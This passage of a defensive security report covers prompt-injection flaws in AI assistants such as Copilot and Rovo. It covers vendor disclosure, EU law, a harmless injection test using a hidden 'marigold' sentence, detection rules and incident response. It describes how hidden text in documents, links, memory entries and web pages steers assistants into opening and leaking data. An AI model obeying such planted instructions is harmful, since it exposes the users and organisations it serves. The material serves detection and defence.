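| CoSnitch | December 2025 to 18 August 2026, about eight months | CVE-2026-24301 | An advisory: critical, no action needed | "Exploited:No" |
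| RovoBlast | 4 November 2025 to 8 July 2026, about eight months | None as of 8 August 2026 | A five-word summary on Bugcrowd | Nothing in that summary |
| Copilot audit fault | 4 July to 17 August 2025, about six weeks | None | Nothing, and Microsoft had no plans to | Nothing |

Eight months is a long time to leave a flaw open when other people can find it, as they often did. Microsoft credits three separate finders for CoSnitch, including one of its own employees. Zenity had disclosed the audit fault a year before Pistachio did, so the six weeks in the table make Microsoft's response look faster than it was. PromptArmor and Varonis independently reached Rovo's data by different routes, and on 8 August The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had closed the route PromptArmor found. These cases don't show that criminals found the same flaws, but they are a reason not to assume that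 only the researcher knew.

Microsoft fixed the audit fault fastest but told customers the least about it. Customers had the most use for a notice in this case because they were still relying on the incomplete logs.

### When does a cloud flaw get a CVE number?

Cloud companies used to say nothing about a flaw unless customers had to do something. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would begin issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak's CVE record has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which is used for such cases.

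The policy does not seem to have changed since. Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory of August 2026 still links to the 2024 post and gives transparency as the reason for the CVE number. Microsoft's staff have not always followed the policy, though. When the Pistachio researcher asked for a CVE number for the audit fault in August 2025, Microsoft first replied that it issues them only when customers need to act, which was the old rule. The researcher replied with a link to the current policy, and Microsoft then explained that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical".

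So a great deal depends on Microsoft's own rating, which can differ from the public severity score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw that scored 5.3 out of 10, a medium score, but that Microsoft rated critical.

Under the CVE programme's broader rules, a company *should* disclose a flaw and give it a number if it could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Pistachio argues that the audit fault met the second test, and this is hard to dispute. A company that had cleared an employee because the log showed no access to a file would need to reconsider that decision. But "should" leaves the choice to the vendor, and The Hacker News found no CVE number for either Rovo flaw.

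### The argument over silent fixes

The vendors' case is, first, that they repair a hosted service for everybody at once. Microsoft (2026) says it updates its cloud services continuously, often with nothing for customers to do. Busy people would then have to read notices about things they can't affect, and there would be many of them. Callahan reports that Microsoft published nine cloud flaws on 3 September 2026 alone, two of them with the maximum score of 10, and that none required customer action. Details can also help attackers find the next variant. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't explained how it fixed CoSnitch, and suggests that this may be for the best.

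Critics reply that a repair protects customers only from the day it arrives. Customers still need to know whether anyone used the flaw before then, and what that means for their legal duties. Pistachio gives the example of health organisations, which may rely on Microsoft's audit log to meet the security requirements of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Similarly, the insurance broker might have to tell its clients if somebody read their medical records through Copilot, but it can't investigate a flaw it has never heard of.

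"No action needed" may be wrong even about the present. Varonis showed that CoSnitch could also plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, and that changing a password did not remove them. Microsoft's advisory describes the flaw as fully mitigated but doesn't mention instructions planted before the fix. Unless Microsoft has removed these itself, users still need to open their memory settings and delete whatever they don't recognise.

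Vendors' silence also leaves disputes that outsiders can't settle. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes one from 2026. Justin O'Leary, a security researcher, reported that a user with a minor backup role could take full control of a group of machines in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft rejected the report in April. O'Leary says the company then quietly changed how the service behaved, which Microsoft denies.

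The vendors' arguments are good reasons to stay quiet until the fix is in place and to leave out the method afterwards, but much weaker reasons for never telling customers. A useful notice could give the dates when the flaw was open, the data an attacker could have reached and the records a customer should check. An attacker would learn little from that. Microsoft already has a way to handle the volume of notices. Since 2024, its update guide has let customers filter out the flaws that need no action.

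### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

A vendor might say it has no evidence of exploitation after searching complete records for the whole period, after searching a few weeks of partial records, or without searching at all.

The difference is easy to quantify. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that somebody used the flaw, and let *s* be the chance that the search would find such use if it had happened. If the search finds nothing, the chance that somebody used the flaw anyway is

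*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose *p* is 10%. A thorough search, with *s* at 90%, lowers the chance to 1.1%, but a poor one, with *s* at 20%, lowers it only to 8.2%, so the customer learns almost nothing. The vendor could truthfully make the same statement after either search.

Microsoft was able to search thoroughly for CoSnitch attacks, but its advisory gives no basis for "Exploited:No". Varonis also reported no evidence of exploitation, but this is weaker support because Varonis doesn't have Microsoft's internal logs and warns that most customers' security tools have a blind spot for Copilot. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) gives a similar warning about Rovo. In its Rovo report, The Hacker News noted that the lack of reported abuse in the two disclosures was not a finding that none had occurred.

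Missing records can also make a search look more effective than it is. If an attacker can cause the gap, as with the audit fault, *s* could be close to zero for the sessions involving an attack.

Vendors sometimes find and report that attackers have exploited a flaw in their products. Security Point Break (2026) describes a flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website-building service, that attackers exploited before Microsoft fixed it in 2025. CISA added it to its public list of exploited flaws. So when a vendor says it found no exploitation, that is some evidence that none occurred, particularly if the vendor explains how it searched.

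### What guidance and law require

In spring 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released guidance on agentic AI with more than 100 recommendations. According to National Law Review's summary, organisations that run agents should monitor and audit them continuously, keep their activity traceable and update their incident response procedures. Vendors are not legally required to follow the recommendations.

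The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is binding. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, according to the text of the law reproduced by Springlex (2024). A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

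Whether this covers a hosted assistant depends on how the vendor supplies it. The CRA applies to products, meaning hardware or software that a customer obtains and operates. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, software that runs remotely usually falls outside the law. However, a product includes any remote processing that its maker designed, or had others design, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

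The CRA therefore probably doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. That would exclude CoSnitch, since Microsoft's advisory lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". The CRA probably does cover a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. Copilot in the desktop version of Word is harder to classify, because Word is an installed product and one of its functions depends on Microsoft's cloud. The Commission's guidance isn't legally binding, and the Commission may publish more on how the CRA fits with the EU's AI Act.

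Services outside the CRA may fall under other EU laws. DLA Piper (2026) names NIS2, which covers digital service providers among others, and DORA, which covers technology services for financial companies. NIS2's rules for cloud providers define an incident as an event that compromises data or services (Springlex, *Article 7 Significant incidents with regard to cloud computing service providers*, 2024). A flaw that a researcher reports privately and nobody has used would not obviously count as an incident.

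The CRA has the same limit. It requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities, but nobody has reported criminal use of any of the four flaws in the table. It would therefore probably not have required a notice about any of them, even if it had been in force and had covered the products. The duty also depends on what the manufacturer knows. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the CRA does not require manufacturers to search their historic products for problems. A vendor that searches its logs for past exploitation may therefore create a legal duty that it could have avoided by not looking. Customers who want a vendor to search for past exploitation, and to tell them about flaws that nobody is known to have used, will mostly have to ask for this in a contract.

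### Questions for a contract

A broker with 600 employees is unlikely to get Microsoft to change its standard terms, but it can send its questions in writing before it renews and keep the answers. A smaller supplier that wants the business may accept the same points as contract clauses.

- **Records:** Which records do you keep of sandbox activity, program output and outgoing connections? For how long, and how quickly can we have those that concern our accounts?
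- **Preservation:** When you receive a credible report of a flaw, will you save the relevant logs that day and search them for past use?
- **Notice:** Will you tell us about any flaw that could have exposed our data or left gaps in our logs, whatever severity you give it and even if you have already fixed it? Within how many days of the fix?
- **Contents:** Will the notice give the dates on which the flaw was open, the data an attacker could have reached and the records we should check?
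- **Past use:** If you report no evidence of exploitation, which records did you search, what period did they cover and what could they have missed?
- **Leftovers:** Will you find and remove anything an attacker may have planted, such as instructions in an assistant's memory, and tell us which accounts were affected?
- **Deadlines:** How long do you allow yourselves to confirm a report and to fix the flaw? If you miss the deadline, will you warn us so that we can switch the feature off?
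- **Switches:** Does each control block every route it appears to block? PromptArmor's attack on Rovo still worked with web search turned off, because Rovo used a separate function to open web addresses.
- **Law:** Do you consider this service to be covered by the CRA, NIS2 or DORA, and who will notify us if you have to report an incident?

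## How does a team turn a new report into tests, alerts and a response plan?

The insurance broker started work on remote prompt execution (RPE) in December, after its log entries from the spring had expired. A hypothetical freight company with 3,000 employees starts on Thursday 30 July 2026, the day Rubrik publishes its account. All the freight company's staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, and one of the six people in its SOC reads new research every morning.

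Fiehler says in Rubrik's announcement that the flaws no longer work, so the analyst has nothing to install. The SOC still decides to test after going through the five questions for judging a new attack class. The deadlines below are illustrative and don't come from any standard, and a smaller team would need longer.

| Step | Owner | Output | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the Copilot audit log | Duty analyst | A copy that goes back 180 days | 30 July |
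| List exposed assistants | Security architect | What each one can read, who can put text in front of it, and how data could leave | 3 August |
| Ask the vendor about past exposure | Supplier manager | An answer, or the word "unknown" | Send by 4 August, close on 21 August |
| Check the records | Detection engineer | A list of fields that an alert would need and the log lacks | 6 August |
| Run a harmless test | Detection engineer | Dated results with the matching log entries | 12 August |
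| Write an alert | Detection engineer | A rule that a test has set off | 26 August |
| Search past activity | Two analysts | A list of odd sessions, each marked as explained or unexplained | 4 September |
| Review | Head of the SOC | A decision to act, test again or watch | 30 October |

### The first week

The analysts save the log first because Microsoft keeps entries for only 180 days by default, so the oldest ones disappear every day. If they waited until they were ready to search, on 4 September, the log would start at 8 March instead of 31 January. The lost entries would include almost four weeks when Microsoft knew about the flaws but had not yet fixed them. A copy made on 5 June, when Positive Technologies listed the post about Lahav's talk, would have gone back to 7 December 2025.

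The architect finds four assistants: Copilot, the developers' coding agents, a chatbot on the company's website that answers questions about shipments, and a note-taking service that the sales team bought without telling anyone. The coding agents go to the top of the list because they read bug reports from strangers, hold access keys and can reach the internet. Whoever types a question to the chatbot also reads the reply, so the chatbot always has a way to pass data to an attacker, and its safety depends on whether it can look up other customers' shipments. Microsoft's June playbook, as TechInformed describes it, includes a ready-made search for agents that can call outside tools.

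The supplier manager's letter to Microsoft has to mention both Copilot and CVE-2026-32193, because that CVE's advisory covers only Azure Kubernetes Service. The manager asks whether Microsoft searched its hosts' outgoing connections for the weeks before the fix, and whether any suspicious ones came from this company's sessions. If Microsoft hasn't answered by 21 August, the manager writes "unknown" in the file, because otherwise somebody will probably remember the silence as a "no". Customers with more bargaining power can ask for regular reports. In its *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, the Western Australian government's WA SOC expects suppliers to report their detection coverage monthly and incidents within 24 hours.

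The detection engineer then checks whether the log contains the data the alert needs. An article from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain. The engineer finds a similar problem with the planned alert. It relies on sensitivity labels, and Copilot's log has a field for them, but the finance department has never labelled its files. Copilot could therefore open the whole payroll without setting off the alert.

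### A harmless test

The test should show whether Copilot follows instructions hidden in a document, without putting real data at risk.

1. IT creates a test account with its own mailbox. Before anything else, the engineer searches from it for words such as "salary", because a new account can often open whatever the company has shared with everyone. IT removes that access before the test goes ahead.
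2. The engineer fills the account with invented files.
3. The engineer writes a supplier's form with one hidden sentence, which asks for the word "marigold" at the end of any summary. It asks for no search, link or message, so if Copilot obeys, the only effect is a word on the screen.
4. The engineer checks Microsoft's rules on testing and tells the head of the SOC which account will run the test and when.
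5. The engineer uploads the form in ten fresh chats, asks for a summary each time, and saves the replies and the log entries.
6. Afterwards the engineer deletes the form and checks the account's Copilot memory for anything left behind.

Nobody should try to reproduce the sandbox escape. That would mean attacking Microsoft's machines, and the company couldn't see the traces anyway.

If "marigold" appears, hidden text can steer Copilot in this company's set-up. The test doesn't show that hidden text could make Copilot hand over a mailbox, because models follow harmless instructions like ICML's far more readily than harmful ones. If the word never appears in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and a different wording might work better. In both cases the engineer should check whether the log entries carry the flag for a detected injection.

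Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that MITRE's Secure AI project had produced guidance and outlines for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool for automating set-up tasks, so that testers can swap in different models. MITRE planned to publish the code through the ATLAS pages on GitHub and later add plugins for Caldera, its tool for running simulated attacks. The blog of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense had not announced a release by 4 December, but the code may still be on GitHub, so a team should look there before writing its own. MITRE's scenario covers the injection, which is only the start of remote prompt execution.

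### Writing the alert and searching the past

The engineer writes two rules. The first raises an urgent alert if the log names a decoy file. The second flags any request in which the user attached a document and Copilot then opened more than 15 confidential items. Microsoft's playbook suggests checking anyone with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, according to TechInformed, but an RPE attack might count as only one event.

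The engineer may need the full two weeks for two rules. UnderDefense (2026), a security company, cites research by Anvilogic and ESG in which 86% of security professionals said they needed a week or more to build, test and deploy one rule. The engineer should not add many more yet. Cunningham (2026), writing about attack techniques that are hard to tell from ordinary work, advises teams to start with one or two and track false positives, analysts' workload and missed detections.

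On 26 August a colleague signs in to the test account, attaches a harmless form and asks Copilot about the invented confidential files. The second rule works, but the alert goes to the mailbox of an analyst who left in the spring.

The engineer would have missed this if they had tested only the rule. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, describes a system that checks the whole chain every week. It runs simulated attacks at random times in a staging environment, which is a copy of GitLab's systems set aside for testing. Before each attack, it registers the alerts that should follow, so that a missing alert is easy to notice. GitLab simulates attacks rather than feeding saved attack logs into its alerting software because saved logs would skip the log collection step, which is one of the most likely to break. The freight company has no staging copy of Copilot, so it has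 to use a test account in the live service.

The analysts then run the second rule on the saved log from 31 January to mid-April. It picks out 31 sessions, and employees can explain 29 of them. Of the two remaining employees, one has left the company and one doesn't remember. The analysts retrieve the text of those two conversations and find only ordinary questions, but this is little evidence that ChatMate wasn't involved, because its prompts would not have been among the user's messages. They record both sessions as unexplained and change the one password that appears in the files Copilot opened.

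### Why a filled-in map is a poor measure of readiness

At the review on 30 October, the finance director asks whether the company is covered. Security teams often answer this with a map of attack techniques, in which a green cell means the team has a rule for that technique. They can now map AI attacks too. Elastic's *MITRE coverage* describes a grid for ATLAS as well as one for ATT&CK. By default, Elastic's product counts the enabled rules linked to each technique, so switching on a ready-made rule can fill a cell even if the rule has never detected anything.

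*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a study of 144 Windows rules by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives teams a reason not to trust such a map. The rules are written in Sigma, an open format that many security products can use.

*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains how the project measures the depth and quality of detection. The project splits each technique into "implementations", or distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, edit the Registry, type a command or supply an XML file. The project collected these implementations from ATT&CK and a public library of small attack tests, and used a language model for much of the sorting. Its software then identifies the log fields each rule uses and counts the implementations the rule could detect.

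If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team scores 2/8. An ordinary coverage map would show the technique in the same green for 2/8 as for 8/8. Even a score of 8/8 covers only the catalogued implementations.

The software also scores each signal on robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal, and precision, which is how well the signal separates attacks from normal work. A rule that looks for one malicious file name can be very precise, but an attacker can avoid it just by renaming the file. In a second case study, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, the Center found that high coverage of techniques can hide weaknesses in all these respects.

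Tests of working defences suggest that a map with a single cell for password theft can hide large differences in how often defences block each method. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) presents results from Picus Labs, whose parent company sells such simulations. Companies' defences blocked Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, 94% of the time when it took passwords from the usual place in Windows memory, 17% when it used other places in memory, and 3% when it used the registry.

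A rule can also stop working while its cell stays green. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that Conifers, another security vendor, examined 14,652 rules in use at its customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Some had faulty logic, searched the wrong table or relied on data that no longer arrived. Others were duplicates, which waste time but don't cause missed attacks, so the share of rules that would fail to catch anything must be lower than 47%. Language models can speed up matching rules to techniques, but Microsoft warns that these matches rest mainly on similar wording and still need tests with real records.

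MITRE's software covers Windows logs, so it can't score the freight company's Copilot rules, but the engineer can score them roughly by hand. Researchers have shown at least four ways to send an assistant new orders from outside: ChatMate's document, Reprompt's link, the memory that ZombAI planted in ChatGPT, and the web page that HiddenLayer used against OpenClaw. The rule about opened items requires an attached document, so it covers at best one of the four. Without that condition, it might also catch an attack that starts with a link, but it would raise more false alarms.

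The head of the SOC gives the finance director three figures instead of a map.

| Measure | Result on 30 October | How a team could flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants with complete records | 1 of 4 | By leaving unapproved assistants off the list |
| Tests that raised an alert | 6 of 10 | By testing only what its rules already catch |
| Time from public report to first test | 13 days | By choosing a late starting date |

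Only the website chatbot, which the company built itself, has complete records. Copilot's records are incomplete because the company can't see what programs in the sandbox return to it. Ten tests are too few to measure the alert rate precisely. Six alerts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so seven out of ten next quarter would not be a sign of progress.

The third figure is measured from Rubrik's account, and would be 68 days if measured from the post of 5 June. It is still worth tracking, because warnings often lead to no action. Conifers found that organisations had some coverage for only 63% of the threats identified as relevant in their own intelligence.

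### Responding when there is no malware to remove

On Tuesday 17 November at 10:40, the second rule raises an alert. Half an hour earlier, an employee in the contracts department attached a customer's form, and Copilot has since opened 43 confidential items, including board minutes. An analyst phones the employee, who had asked Copilot only for help with the form.

Two analysts start work at the same time, one to stop the access and the other to save the evidence. With ordinary malware, the SOC would isolate the laptop and clean it, but this laptop has nothing to clean, and wiping it could destroy the form.

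**The first analyst stops the access** by ending the employee's sessions and revoking the tokens that keep apps signed in. A new password may not be enough, and a token already in use can sometimes work until it expires, so the analyst also disconnects Copilot from the data by removing the employee's licence and any links to other systems. For a coding agent, the analyst would stop the agent, detach its tools and replace every key it could read. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends shutdown controls that are approved in advance. Without that approval, the analysts could lose an hour looking for a manager with the authority to switch Copilot off.

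The second analyst saves the session records by exporting the audit entries, keeping the form, and putting a hold on the employee's mailbox and chats so that no one can delete the prompts and replies. The most urgent request is to Microsoft for records from the sandbox and its host, which may not last long after the session ends. Legal 500 also recommends saving records of tool use and messages between agents. Its advice is for AI agents that exceed their limits without a human attacker, but investigators need the same records here.

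**The analysts look for lasting changes.** The attacker may have put instructions in Copilot's memory, created or shared an agent, or weakened its sign-in or logging settings. The analysts copy anything suspicious before they remove it.

**The analysts work out what the attacker could have seen.** The employee has permission to open 31,000 files, and the log names 43 items that Copilot opened. The attacker may have received the contents of all 43 or only a few. Under Microsoft's playbook, according to TechInformed, analysts use the logged items to estimate the "blast radius" and compare them with the company's data classification. This relies on a complete log, so if recent tests have found missing entries, the analysts also have to consider the other files, starting with the most sensitive. They change any password that appears in the 43 items without waiting for signs that somebody has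 used it.

The company has to decide whom to tell. Six of the items contain personal details of 2,100 people, and nobody can show whether the attacker read them. If nothing happened, telling all 2,100 would worry them needlessly and might make them ignore the next warning. But the lack of evidence of theft is little reassurance, because the company has no record of what data left. A cautious working assumption is that the attacker read everything Copilot opened after the employee attached the form.

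The company's lawyers then have to apply the contracts and the laws on privacy and security incidents. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The lawyers and the SOC should therefore agree in advance on what to do when the logs are inconclusive. They can rehearse the decision with an imaginary case like this one.

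**The response plan sets conditions for switching Copilot back on.** Legal 500 advises companies to set clear criteria for restarting a system. The freight company might require an empty memory, new tokens and an explanation from Microsoft of how the attacker got in. If Microsoft can't explain it, the employee could get Copilot back with access to fewer files.

### Limits that reduce harm even if detection fails

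If the rule had not raised the alert, the attacker could have asked for any of the 31,000 files. In this example, the employee can open 26,000 of them only because somebody shared folders with the whole company. Ending that company-wide sharing would put 84% of the files out of the attacker's reach.

Companies have good reason to rely on such limits. In Picus's tests inside companies' networks, defences blocked 85–90% of attempts to move between machines or gain higher privileges, but only about 10% of attempts to map the network or list its shared folders. An RPE attacker who asks Copilot which documents mention a merger is also quietly searching for information.

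The company can also move passwords out of documents, and exclude board papers and staff files from Copilot's searches if few people need them there. Coding agents should have their own accounts with narrow permissions, rather than the developer's full permissions. Where possible, the company should keep agents that read strangers' text away from private data, and monitor any exceptions most closely.

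Limits on outbound traffic help where the company controls the connection. On a developer's laptop, the company can allow only approved addresses and make agents install software from an internal store of checked packages. These limits would have blocked Tenet's agentjacking test, in which the agent downloaded a package from a public registry. They would not have stopped ChatMate, whose connection to the attacker left from Microsoft's host. For Copilot, the company can only switch off the web functions and outside connections that its staff don't need.

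Attackers can also use addresses that a company has to allow. ZombAI fetched its instructions from GitHub, which few software teams could block. An agent that needs GitHub should hold only keys that expire within hours and cover only its current task.
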